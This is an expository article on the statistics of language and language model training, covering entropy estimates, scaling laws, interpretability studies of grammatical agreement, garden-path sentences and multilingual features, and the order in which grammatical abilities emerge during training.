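In a more detailed version, the person kept guessing until the letter was right. If *q<sub>i</sub>* is the fraction of letters that took *i* guesses, Shannon showed that the entropy *H* for an ideal guesser satisfies

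Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *i*(*q<sub>i</sub>* − *q*<sub>*i*+1</sub>) log<sub>2</sub> *i* ≤ *H* ≤ −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *q<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *q<sub>i</sub>*.

The upper bound holds because the numbers of guesses contain all the information in the text, so the text can't have more entropy than those numbers. With about 100 letters of context, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100, and the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Shannon concluded that the entropy was around one bit per letter. His samples were small, and the lower bound strictly applies only to an ideal guesser, though he argued that this made little difference.

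Language models can now replace the person guessing, with the advantage of giving a probability for every option. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 925 Reddit stories in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*. The loss was 2.56 nats per token, or 3.69 bits. They assume three to four characters per token, which gives 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character.

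| Basis of the prediction | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| 27 equally likely symbols (26 letters and the space) | 4.76 |
| Letter frequencies | 4.03 |
| The preceding letter | 3.32 |
| The two preceding letters | 3.1 |
| Word frequencies | 2.14 |
| A person with about 100 letters of context | 0.6–1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B on fiction | 0.9–1.2 |

The comparison is rough because Shannon left out punctuation and capital letters. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) used the same 27 symbols and got 0.77 bits for English books from Project Gutenberg with a statistical method that uses no language model.

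Shannon suspected that longer contexts would lower the figure further. Scheibner and colleagues found that on web pages the loss was within his bounds at 100 characters and still falling at around 10,000. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) tested longer contexts on 500 old books and 500 scientific documents, most about half a million characters long. Each doubling of the context lowered the loss by roughly 80% as much as the previous doubling. For books, increasing the context from 16 tokens to about 100,000 characters reduced the models' uncertainty by 1.3 to 1.4 bits per token. Some of this benefit depends on how the text is arranged, because the context became less useful when Lufkin and colleagues cut it into chunks and shuffled all but the last. A model that has learned spelling and grammar can therefore still lower its loss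 by making better use of text from many pages earlier.

### Scaling laws

Developers have found that the loss falls in a regular way as they enlarge a model or its corpus. Jared Kaplan and colleagues described these scaling laws for language models in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues revised them in 2022. A common version is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N<sup>a</sup>* + *B*/*D<sup>b</sup>*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and researchers fit the other quantities to measurements. *E* is a floor that no amount of growth removes, and it corresponds to the entropy of the text. The amount of computation is about 6*ND* operations, which for Llama 3.1 405B, with its 15 trillion tokens, is 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, argue that this combined formula often fits worse than separate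 curves for *N* and *D*, but those curves are power laws as well.

If the exponent is small, the loss falls slowly as the amount of text grows. If *b* were 0.185, ten times as much text would cut the part of the loss that depends on data by 35%, and halving that part would take about 42 times as much text. For a long time researchers could only measure the exponents, because no theory could predict them for real text.

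In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derived the exponent for data from two measurable properties of a corpus. The first is how quickly the relation between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them. For every pair of tokens, they took the probability of finding them *n* places apart and subtracted the probability expected by chance. This gives a table much like the co-occurrence tables for word vectors, and the strength of its strongest pattern falls roughly as *n*<sup>−β</sup>. The second property is how much extra context helps predict the next token. They assumed that *H<sub>n</sub>*, the uncertainty about the next token given the previous *n*, exceeds its floor *H*<sub>∞</sub> by an amount that shrinks as *n*<sup>−γ</sup>.

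A corpus of *D* tokens gives only an approximate picture of these relations, with random errors of about 1/√*D*. A relation at distance *n* stands out from this noise only if *n*<sup>−β</sup> is larger than *D*<sup>−1/2</sup>. The longest distance the model can learn to use is therefore proportional to

*n*\* ∝ *D*<sup>1/(2β)</sup>.

If the model makes nearly full use of the context up to that distance, its remaining loss is about *H*<sub>*n*\*</sub>. Putting *n*\* into the formula for the uncertainty gives

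*L* − *H*<sub>∞</sub> ∝ *D*<sup>−γ/(2β)</sup>.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles.

| Corpus | γ | β | Predicted exponent γ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on different amounts of each corpus. The measured slopes agreed with the predictions within the margins of error, for fits to as many as 10 of the first 12 data points on TinyStories and to all 8 on WikiText. The loss curves for different context lengths nearly coincided after rescaling with β and γ. This supports the proposed mechanism, in which more training text mainly lets a model use words from further back.

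The evidence for this formula has some weaknesses. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models because counting every possible context is infeasible, though models of different designs gave consistent values. The relation between tokens in WikiText does not follow a single power law, and they used only the part for short distances. Even their largest corpora made only a few tens of tokens of context usable, or a few sentences. Nobody knows whether the formula holds for models that train on trillions of tokens.

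The fitted exponents also depend on how the floor, *H*<sub>∞</sub>, is treated. The rescaling in effect sets it to zero. Barkeshli and colleagues instead estimate it from the data. They get exponents of around 0.5 for small models trained on English and warn that leaving out the floor can reduce a fitted exponent by more than half. Cagnetta and colleagues' predictions and measurements still match each other, but their exponents aren't directly comparable with those from studies that fit a floor.

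Barkeshli and colleagues also showed that a power law in the loss need not come from power laws in the data. They trained two-layer models to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points with randomly placed links. Neither the network nor the walks had any power-law structure, yet the loss fell as a power of the amount of data. The next point in such a walk depends only on the current one, so the model cannot improve by using more context, only by estimating the same probabilities more accurately. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory assumes that this kind of improvement happens quickly in language. The random walks therefore do not contradict the theory, but they show that the shape of a loss curve is not enough to identify what a model is learning.

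### What the loss does not reward

The loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in a given context, whether or not the continuation is true. Suppose 60% of sentences beginning "The Great Wall of China is" continue with "visible from the Moon" and 40% with "not visible from the Moon". The best prediction gives "visible" a probability of 0.6 and "not" 0.4, for an average loss of 0.97 bits. A model that gave the correct "not" a probability of 0.99 and "visible" 0.01 would have an average loss of 4 bits. Favoring the true continuation lowers the loss only to the extent that writers are accurate, as they mostly are about the capital of France. A model can also lower its loss by learning which contexts, such as an astronomy textbook, tend to contain the correct version.

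The formula doesn't measure usefulness either. "What is the capital of France?" may be the first line of a geography test, in which case the likely continuation is another question rather than the answer. The formula also gives every token the same weight, so failing to predict the "not" in a warning about medicine is penalized no more than failing to predict it in a joke.

The loss can't distinguish two states of the world that would lead people to write the same text. If nobody has written anything that depends on the colour of a certain kitchen table, a model that represented the colour correctly would predict the corpus no better than one that got it wrong. Likewise, the gradient for "are" in a sentence about the keys to a cabinet depends on the words in the corpus, and would be the same if the cabinet had never existed.

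## How a trained model interprets a sentence

To understand "The keys to the cabinet by the bank are rusty", a reader has to connect "are" with "keys", although "cabinet" and "bank" are closer to it, and decide whether the bank is a business or the side of a river. The same two problems arise for a language model. Most current models handle them with a transformer, a network made of layers of attention and feed-forward units.

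### From embeddings to a prediction

If every word is one token, "The keys to the cabinet by the bank" becomes eight embeddings. The embedding for "bank" is the same whether the word means a business or a riverbank. Each position then has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) explains that this vector contains little more than the token's identity at first and determines the model's prediction by the last layer.

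Attention layers move information between positions. Each one has several heads, which work in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at position *i* by three tables of parameters to get a query *q<sub>i</sub>*, a key *k<sub>i</sub>* (no relation to the keys in the sentence) and a value *v<sub>i</sub>*. It then computes

*a<sub>ij</sub>* = e<sup>*q<sub>i</sub>*·*k<sub>j</sub>*/√*d*</sup> / Σ<sub>*m*≤*i*</sub> e<sup>*q<sub>i</sub>*·*k<sub>m</sub>*/√*d*</sup> and *o<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*≤*i*</sub> *a<sub>ij</sub>* *v<sub>j</sub>*,

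where *d* is the length of the query. In words, the head scores every position up to *i* by the dot product of its key with the query from *i*, and scales the scores down so that they don't grow with the length of the vectors. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one and takes the weighted average of the values. One more table of parameters converts this average to the right length, and the model adds the result to the vector at *i*.

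Suppose a head at "bank" gives "keys" a scaled score of 3, "cabinet" a score of 1 and the other six tokens a score of 0. The weights are 0.697 for "keys", 0.094 for "cabinet" and 0.035 for each of the others. Suppose also one entry of the value is +1 for plural nouns, −1 for singular nouns and 0 for other words. Its weighted average is 0.697 − 0.094 − 0.035 = 0.568, so the vector at "bank" now contains evidence that the subject is plural. An unweighted average would have been negative, because two of the three nouns are singular.

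Different heads learn to attend to different things. Induction heads, for example, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Transformers also encode the position of each token, because otherwise the scores would not depend on word order. The sums stop at *i*, so the vector at "bank" can draw on "cabinet" but not on "rusty". If a later word shows that the bank is a riverbank, only the vectors from that word onwards can reflect it.

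A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes the dot product of the position's vector and the neuron's input weights, then passes the result through a function that turns most negative numbers into nearly zero. The neuron multiplies its output vector by the function's output and adds the product to the residual stream. A neuron whose input weights match plural nouns could strengthen the plural sign at "keys" before a head copies it to "bank". Pythia-1b, an open model with a billion parameters, has 16 layers, each with 8 heads and 8,192 neurons. After the last layer, the vector at "bank" is the *h* used to compute the scores for "is", "are" and every other token.

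### Probes, sparse features and interventions

Nobody assigns these jobs to heads and neurons, so researchers have to work out afterwards what a trained network represents. One tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal vectors. To find out whether the network represents the subject's number, researchers might save the vector just before the verb in thousands of sentences and label each one singular or plural. The probe learns weights *w* and a constant *b* that make σ(*w*·*x* + *b*) close to 1 when the saved vector *x* comes from a sentence with a plural subject and close to 0 when the subject is singular. The researchers then test it on new sentences. *Under the Hood* (2018) applied such classifiers to agreement in recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Probing became very popular after John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced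 a probe for the structure of whole sentences in 2019.

Another approach is to look at what activates single neurons, but many neurons respond to unrelated things. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, mention one that responds to sentences about the meanings of songs, objects in containers and historical dates. They used sparse autoencoders instead, which convert a vector *x* into a much longer list of features *f* and then try to rebuild *x* from it:

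*f* = ReLU(*W<sub>e</sub>*(*x* − *b<sub>d</sub>*) + *b<sub>e</sub>*), *x̂* = *W<sub>d</sub>* *f* + *b<sub>d</sub>*.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes *x̂* resemble *x* but penalizes active features, so only a few of each autoencoder's 32,768 features are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. One of Hanna and Mueller's features is active wherever a subordinate clause could end.

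Probes and sparse features show what information a vector contains, but not whether the model uses it. Suppose one entry of the vector at "bank" records whether the subject is plural, but no later layer gives this entry any weight. A probe could read the entry perfectly even though it affects no prediction. To find out whether the model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and watch the output. They can replace part of a vector with its average over many sentences, which removes the information, or with its value from another sentence. If putting in the value from "The key to the cabinet" makes the model predict "is" instead of "are", the model was using that part of the vector.

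An intervention that has little effect is harder to interpret. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) reported that grammatical number became easier to decode after the seventh layer of a GPT-2 model, but that disabling the circuits found there and elsewhere only slightly lowered the model's accuracy on agreement. Several circuits may have been computing the subject's number at once, with the others compensating when one was disabled.

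### How "are" comes to agree with "keys"

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses interventions to trace subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b. It compares pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and counts a pair as correct only if the model favours the right verb after both. The model got 94.8% of 192 test pairs right. Its errors came in sentences where the noun between the subject and the verb differed in number from the subject.

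They measured the model's preference by *G*, the average of log [*p*(is)/*p*(are)] or the equivalent for other verbs. *G* was +3.48 after singular subjects and −3.48 after plural ones. With natural logarithms, the correct verb form was typically about 32 times as probable as the other. They then found a circuit, a small set of components that produces this preference, consisting of 18 neurons and one attention head.

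Ten of the neurons act at the subject. They respond strongly to plural nouns, and about equally weakly to singular nouns and words that aren't nouns. The head, in layer 13, carries this information to the position before the verb. The other eight neurons, in the last two layers, adjust the scores of the verbs there. Some make the correct form more likely, and others, oddly, make it less likely.

When Yao and colleagues replaced the activity of the whole circuit with its average, the gap after singular subjects fell by 78%, from 3.48 to 0.76. This percentage measures how necessary the circuit is. When they instead gave the circuit its activity from the matching plural sentence, the gap fell to −2.29, so the model favoured the plural verb after "The key to the cabinet". This is 83% of the change produced by replacing the subject itself, a percentage they call sufficiency. Including every neuron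 at the same positions and layers, about 6,000 times as many, raises necessity only to 83% and sufficiency only to 88%.

The circuit also worked in sentences that they had not used to find it.

| What separates subject and verb | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase like "to the cabinet" | 78% | 83% |
| A clause like "that open the cabinet" | 86% | 89% |
| A clause like "that the guard lost" | 76% | 80% |
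| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Various material, in 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The head's value has 256 dimensions, but almost all of its effect comes from a single direction. Swapping only the component along this direction had a sufficiency of 71%, compared with 68% for swapping the whole head, and swapping the other 255 dimensions did almost nothing. The real mechanism is therefore quite close to the single entry of +1 or −1 in the toy example.

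Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found much the same arrangement in Google's Gemma 2B. One head writes the subject's number along a single direction, and a later neuron that reads this direction promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reports that when Ferrando and Costa-jussà pushed the activity for Spanish sentences toward that for English ones, the predicted Spanish verb changed number.

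Yao and colleagues do not claim to have found the whole mechanism. They chose some of the neurons by hand, another head carries part of the signal, and the circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb.

Other results suggest that models don't apply the rule equally well to all words. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that accuracy depends on the particular noun and verb and is worse for rare verbs. For these, models that fill in missing words tend to choose whichever form was more common in their training text. They seem to be relying on a shallow cue, since grammar rules are supposed to hold whatever the words are, though people make similar mistakes. *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences* (2022) gives the example "The readiness of our conventional forces are at an all-time low", a type of sentence that people often prefer to the correct version.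 People also do worse at agreement over long distances when the sentence is meaningless, though the survey notes that models' accuracy falls more.

### Sentences that mislead at first

Someone who reads "After the politician signed the bill" will probably take "the bill" to be what the politician signed, and expect a comma next. If the next word is "was", as in "After the politician signed the bill was law", then "the bill" has to be the subject of a new clause, and the sentence is missing a comma after "signed". Psychologists call these garden-path sentences and study how long readers take to recover from them. Hanna and Mueller used them to find out whether a model represents the structure of a sentence before the sentence is complete.

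Researchers started with 72 sentences of three types and analysed two of the types in detail, tracing which sparse features affected the next word or punctuation mark chosen by the small model Pythia-70m. In sentences like the one about the politician, they found 65 features that affected the choice between a comma and "was" after "the bill". In sentences like the one about the guitarist, they found 155 that affected the choice between a full stop and "was" after "The guitarist knew the song". Most features in the early layers detected a single word, while many in the later layers detected subjects, objects or the ends of clauses.

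To test these labels, the researchers forced the features to take new values. In the politician sentences, they switched on the features for subjects at "bill" and switched off those for objects. They also switched the end-of-clause features on at "signed" and off at "bill". This made the model favour "was" instead of the comma. The opposite change to the guitarist sentences made it favour the full stop instead of "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect in either case, so general disruption can't explain the result.

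The model represented both readings of the ambiguous sentences at once. On average, more than half of the features for each reading were active, and a probe for sentence structure also gave both readings a moderate probability. Keeping both readings is useful for prediction because the text could still continue either way.

Some influential features had no sensible connection to either reading. For example, a detector for the word "the" affected the choice, although "the" appears in both. The traced features also don't account for the model's full behaviour. On a scale where 1 means they reproduced it exactly, they scored 0.20 for the guitarist sentences and 3.48 for the politician sentences.

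Hanna and Mueller then asked a larger model, Gemma-2-2b, yes-or-no questions about completed sentences. For example, after "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no, because the boy is the one who was fed. The model answered 83.3% of the questions correctly for one type of sentence and 70.9% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Almost none of the features behind these answers had helped predict how the sentences would continue, and changing the features used for prediction made little difference to the answers. The features that most influenced the answers promoted "Yes" or "No" in general, and some of them typically respond to phrases like "Of course". So a model can represent a sentence's structure and use it to predict the next word, but make little use of it when answering a question about what the sentence meant.

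### When an ambiguous word takes on one meaning

Attention can help to choose between the two senses of "bank" by adding information from the words before it, so that after "The keys to the canoe by the" its vector may move towards the river. Gurnee and colleagues studied how such a choice develops from layer to layer, using artificial words that were ambiguous between two countries. In sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of two embeddings,

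(1 − α)*e<sub>B</sub>* + α*e<sub>A</sub>*,

and varied α from 0 to 1, for 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. They did this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the company Anthropic.

In the early layers, the vector at the gap moved smoothly from one country to the other as α increased. From a little over a third of the way through the network onward, it was nearly always close to one country or the other, and switched abruptly at a certain value of α. Even the most even mixtures usually ended up as one of the two, and which one varied with the sentence.

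The vector for "bank" may well settle in a similar way, although training included many uses of "bank" in both senses and no mixtures of two countries. In the garden-path sentences, by contrast, both readings remained active. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the garden-path tests used a far smaller model and concerned sentence structure rather than the identity of a word.

### Meanings shared between languages

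"Small", "petit" and "小" are English, French and Chinese words for much the same idea. If a model had only learned which English words go together, we would expect it to process the three words separately. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered when asked for the opposite of "small" in each language.

They used a method from *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. The method starts with a replacement model, in which sparse features (30 million in this case) replace the feed-forward neurons. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features affected one another and the output for a given text. The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by changing the features in that model.

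Of the 27 features that Lindsey and colleagues identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. These represent smallness, the idea of an opposite, and largeness. Other features keep track of the language and turn the result into "large", "grand" or "大". In one experiment, the researchers suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms taken from an English text. Claude then gave a word similar to "small" in the language of the question. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", Claude gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. They could also change the language without changing the rest of the calculation.

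In longer passages, languages shared the most features in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were much more specific to each language. Sharing was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. The difference between layers suggests that many of the conventions of English matter mainly at the beginning, where the model converts words into something more general, and at the end, where it chooses words. However, the shared features are more strongly connected to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

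These interventions give strong evidence for this example but weaker evidence about language in general. To get a synonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to make the features six times as active as in the original text. Only 10 of the 27 features had an important influence in all three languages. The method also doesn't explain how the model computes its attention weights, and in the French case an important step seemed to work by changing where the heads attended. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the texts they try, and that they chose to present successes.

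### Grammar outside the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues developed another way to read a model's internal vectors. They calculated how a small change to the vector at one position in layer *ℓ* affects the final vectors at that position and all later ones, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

*J<sub>ℓ</sub>* = E[∂*h*<sub>final,*t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>*ℓ*,*t*</sub>], with *t*′ ≥ *t*.

Multiplying a vector by *J<sub>ℓ</sub>* and then by the output vectors gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the vector makes the model more likely to use, immediately or later. Each token thus has its own direction in every layer, and the J-space contains whatever a few of these directions can represent together. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the internal vectors.

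This small part is important for some kinds of understanding. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to work out that the animal is a spider. The word "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although it wasn't in the question or the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 such questions. All the main results are for Anthropic's own models, but Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model.

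Much of grammar doesn't seem to depend on the J-space. In one experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage, and Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in its language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap almost always changed Claude's answers about the language but hardly affected its continuations.

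They also removed the ten most active directions at every position in a wide band of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. The model then almost never answered correctly when a question needed an intermediate step, like the one about the spider. But it could still judge whether sentences were acceptable English and find answers in a passage about as well as before. The sparse features outside the J-space mostly had to do with syntax and other low-level matters. This makes sense, since a model has to keep track of whether the subject is plural in nearly every sentence but seldom needs the word "plural".

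### How well different parts of grammar are studied

Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 articles published up to July 2025, which report 3,074 results on grammar in transformers. Many of the articles use pairs of sentences such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", and check whether the model gives the correct one a higher probability. On BLiMP, a large collection of such pairs for English, models averaged 72%, while guessing would score 50%. In 7 of 11 categories, the best model for that category did at least as well as people.

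| Part of grammar | Amount of research | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Large | Medians above 85% on BLiMP |
| Parts of speech | Large | Above average |
| Nested structure of sentences | Large | Below average, with very mixed tests |
| What words like "themselves" can refer to | Small | Median below 75% on BLiMP |
| Negation, and words like "ever" that depend on it | Small | Median below 75% on BLiMP for words like "ever" |
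| Omitted words, as in "Anna has two bikes and Ben has three" | Small | Some models match people, but perhaps only because the test is easy |

The best-studied phenomena mostly concern form. Those that also depend on meaning have received much less attention, and models generally do worse on them. A reader has to handle these to know whose bike Anna lent. The research is also narrow in the languages and models it covers, with 69% of the articles covering only English and 58% of the results coming from BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words, and its variants.

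The evidence from inside the networks is weaker than it first looks. Probes recovered grammatical information in 85% of 147 studies, and 79% of 140 studies of internal mechanisms reported clear evidence of grammatical knowledge. These percentages are probably somewhat too high, because journals prefer positive results. A more serious problem is that probes did about equally well on every part of grammar, whereas the models' actual performance varied a great deal. If probes measured what models use, they should do better on the parts of grammar that models handle well. Graichen and colleagues also found that only 19% of the work used interventions.

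The objection that a probe can find structure the model never uses therefore holds for much of this literature. It doesn't apply to the agreement circuit or the garden-path features, because changing those changed the model's predictions in the expected direction. The same experiments also found shallow cues, such as the detector for "the". Tang and colleagues' crude marker for removed objects is another shallow cue. A model can get "The keys to the cabinet by the bank are" right using a mechanism that represents the subject, and still get a similar sentence wrong because the verb is rare.

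## The order in which language abilities appear during training

The trained Pythia-1b uses a small circuit to connect "are" with "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", which it could not do before training, when it was a network of random numbers. Researchers can find out when such abilities appear because some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) notes that each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, from the initial random network to one trained on 300 billion tokens. The early checkpoints are close together, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the later ones come every 1,000 steps, or about every 2 billion tokens.

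The usual test uses minimal pairs, such as those in BLiMP. The two sentences in a pair differ in one feature, and only one is correct. The test needs no instructions or written answers, so it works even on a model that can't yet produce a sentence.

### Word frequencies and short phrases

Models first learn which words are common. An *n*-gram is a sequence of *n* words, and an *n*-gram model predicts each word from how often it followed the previous *n* − 1 words in the corpus. A 1-gram model uses only word frequency, so it predicts "the" everywhere. After "The keys to the cabinet", a 2-gram model uses only "cabinet" and would probably predict "is". A 5-gram model can use "keys to the cabinet" if the corpus contains this phrase, but with an extra word before "cabinet", "keys" is no longer among the four words it uses.

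Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared such predictions with those of 1,418 checkpoints. They used about 78,000 words in sentences from the web, none of which had been in the training text of any of the models. The checkpoints' predictions resembled word frequencies most closely at first, then 2-grams, and so on up to 5-grams. They then fitted the formula

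log *p* = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> log *p*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>5</sub> log *p*<sub>5</sub> + *b<sub>s</sub>* *s*,

where *p* is the model's probability for a word, *p*<sub>1</sub> the word's frequency, *p*<sub>5</sub> its 5-gram probability and *s* the cosine similarity between its embedding and the average embedding of the words before it. In the first phase of training *b*<sub>1</sub> rises steeply while *b*<sub>5</sub> stays at or slightly below zero. Then *b*<sub>1</sub> falls and *b*<sub>5</sub> rises, and later both level off. When the influence of frequency was at its peak, the formula explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in a model's predictions. At that point a network with billions of parameters does little that a table of word counts couldn't do.

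The share explained fell afterwards, most in the largest models, but never dropped below half. The same phases occurred in transformers and in two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. From step 80 onward, the predictions of comparable models of all three designs correlated at 0.93 or more. This suggests that the order comes mainly from the task of predicting text, not from anything specific to transformers.

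The weight on similarity, *b<sub>s</sub>*, also rises in the first phase. Very early in training, then, models favour words related to the topic. This is a loose kind of knowledge about meaning, since it doesn't depend on word order.

### From word endings to grammatical categories

A model can't learn to make a verb agree with a distant subject from short phrases alone. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) reports that Pythia-1b's accuracy on agreement pairs from BLiMP rose from about 50% after 128 million tokens to over 90% after 4 billion, or 1.4% of its training text. The model seems to have learned pairs with irregular plurals such as "women" before pairs with a distracting clause between subject and verb.

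To find out what changed inside the model, they needed features that they could compare between checkpoints. A separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint would give lists of features that don't correspond. They therefore used a crosscoder, which learns one list for several checkpoints at once:

*f* = ReLU(Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *W<sub>e</sub><sup>c</sup>* *x<sub>c</sub>* + *b<sub>e</sub>*), *x̂<sub>c</sub>* = *W<sub>d</sub><sup>c</sup>* *f* + *b<sub>d</sub><sup>c</sup>*.

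Here *x<sub>c</sub>* is the vector for a token in the middle layer of checkpoint *c*, and each checkpoint has its own tables *W<sub>e</sub>* and *W<sub>d</sub>*. Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much switching off each feature would reduce each checkpoint's preference for the correct verb. They then divided the size of this effect by the sum of its sizes at all three checkpoints to find the checkpoint where the feature mattered most.

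| The feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns made from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relies partly on features that detect single tokens, and features for general grammatical categories take over later. It can therefore choose "are" after "The vans" before it has anything like a category of plural nouns. The features kept changing between 4 and 286 billion training tokens, although accuracy hardly changed. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, the languages shared more of their most important agreement features after 341 billion tokens than after 55 billion, again at similar accuracy. Hindi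 and Arabic shared fewer than the European languages. Labelling the features is a matter of judgement, and Bayazit and colleagues mostly estimated the features' effects from gradients, which is less reliable than switching each feature off.

That picture might suggest that models learn grammar one word at a time. *Humans and transformer LMs*, by Jian and Manning (2026), tests this idea by drawing on a dispute about how children learn language. Some researchers think children first store sentences with particular verbs and generalize from them later. Others think children form general categories early, which would explain why some children say things like "you can't happy me".

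Jian and Manning looked at what GPT-2 expected after phrases like "gave away free burritos to the", which calls for a recipient, and "goes to the", which calls for a place. For each verb, they averaged the model's predictions over many real sentences. They then compared the averages *A* and *B* for two verbs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

*D*(*A*, *B*) = ½ Σ *A* log(*A*/*M*) + ½ Σ *B* log(*B*/*M*), with *M* = (*A* + *B*)/2,

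where the sums run over all tokens. It is zero when the predictions are identical and grows smoothly as they separate. If the model had learned verb by verb, "give" and "sell" would have drifted apart before verbs of giving as a group differed from verbs of motion. Across 450 checkpoints, the opposite happened. The two groups separated about 50 steps before the verbs within them began to differ. For two other groups, with verbs like "speak" and "spray", both changes began together. Simply counting the words that followed each verb in the corpus gave the item-by-item pattern instead, so the early grouping came from the model and was not just a property of the text.

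Before step 100, the model learned which verbs take an object, and it learned the verb groups after that. It learned relative clauses, as in "the person that they sold the land to", around step 950 for verbs like "speak" and around step 1,900 for verbs like "give". Michaelov and colleagues give half a million tokens per step for these models, so this is roughly 0.5 and 1 billion tokens, within the same range as agreement in Pythia-1b. The generalization was still limited, since the model learned relative clauses separately for the two groups of verbs. Jian and Manning, who tested one small model in one language, find that the order broadly matches children's development, but warn that it may only reflect how common each construction is.

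Jian and Manning's result is compatible with the single-token detectors. Bayazit and colleagues looked for the features behind correct subject-verb agreement, whereas Jian and Manning measured which verbs lead the model to predict similar nouns. A model could treat verbs of giving alike from the start and still use the ending of "vans" to predict "are".

### "Let alone" and "not to mention"

The expression "let alone", as in "He doesn't like shrimp, let alone squid", has its own grammar and meaning, so researchers can test separately when a model learns each. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) does this for "let alone", "not to mention", "much less" and "never mind". Linguists call these paired-focus constructions because they set two phrases against each other on a scale, and the second is normally the more extreme.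 Someone who says "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the tiny one is easier to lift.

The tests of form used changes that are acceptable with "and" but not with expressions such as "let alone". For example, "I could lift a tiny rock and a huge one" is fine, but "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" is not, because "let alone" generally needs a negative.

The test of meaning was harder to design, since a model could favor the right answer from general information about rocks without understanding "let alone". Scivetti and colleagues measured how much more probable the model rated "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" than the same sentence with "harder", once after the sentence with "let alone" and once after the same sentence with "or". An answer counted as correct if the preference for "easier" was stronger after "let alone". For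 example, a preference of 5 bits after "let alone" and 3 bits after "or" would be correct, because the construction added 2 bits, while 3 bits in both cases would be a failure. There were about 3,500 such items for each construction.

At the end of training, nearly all of the 36 models knew the form, but many of them failed on the meaning.

| Model | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 98.0% | 36.2% |
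| Pythia-410m | 99.4% | 52.0% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 96.7% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-2.8b | 96.4% | 86.7% |
| Pythia-12b | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 94.6% | 80.1% |

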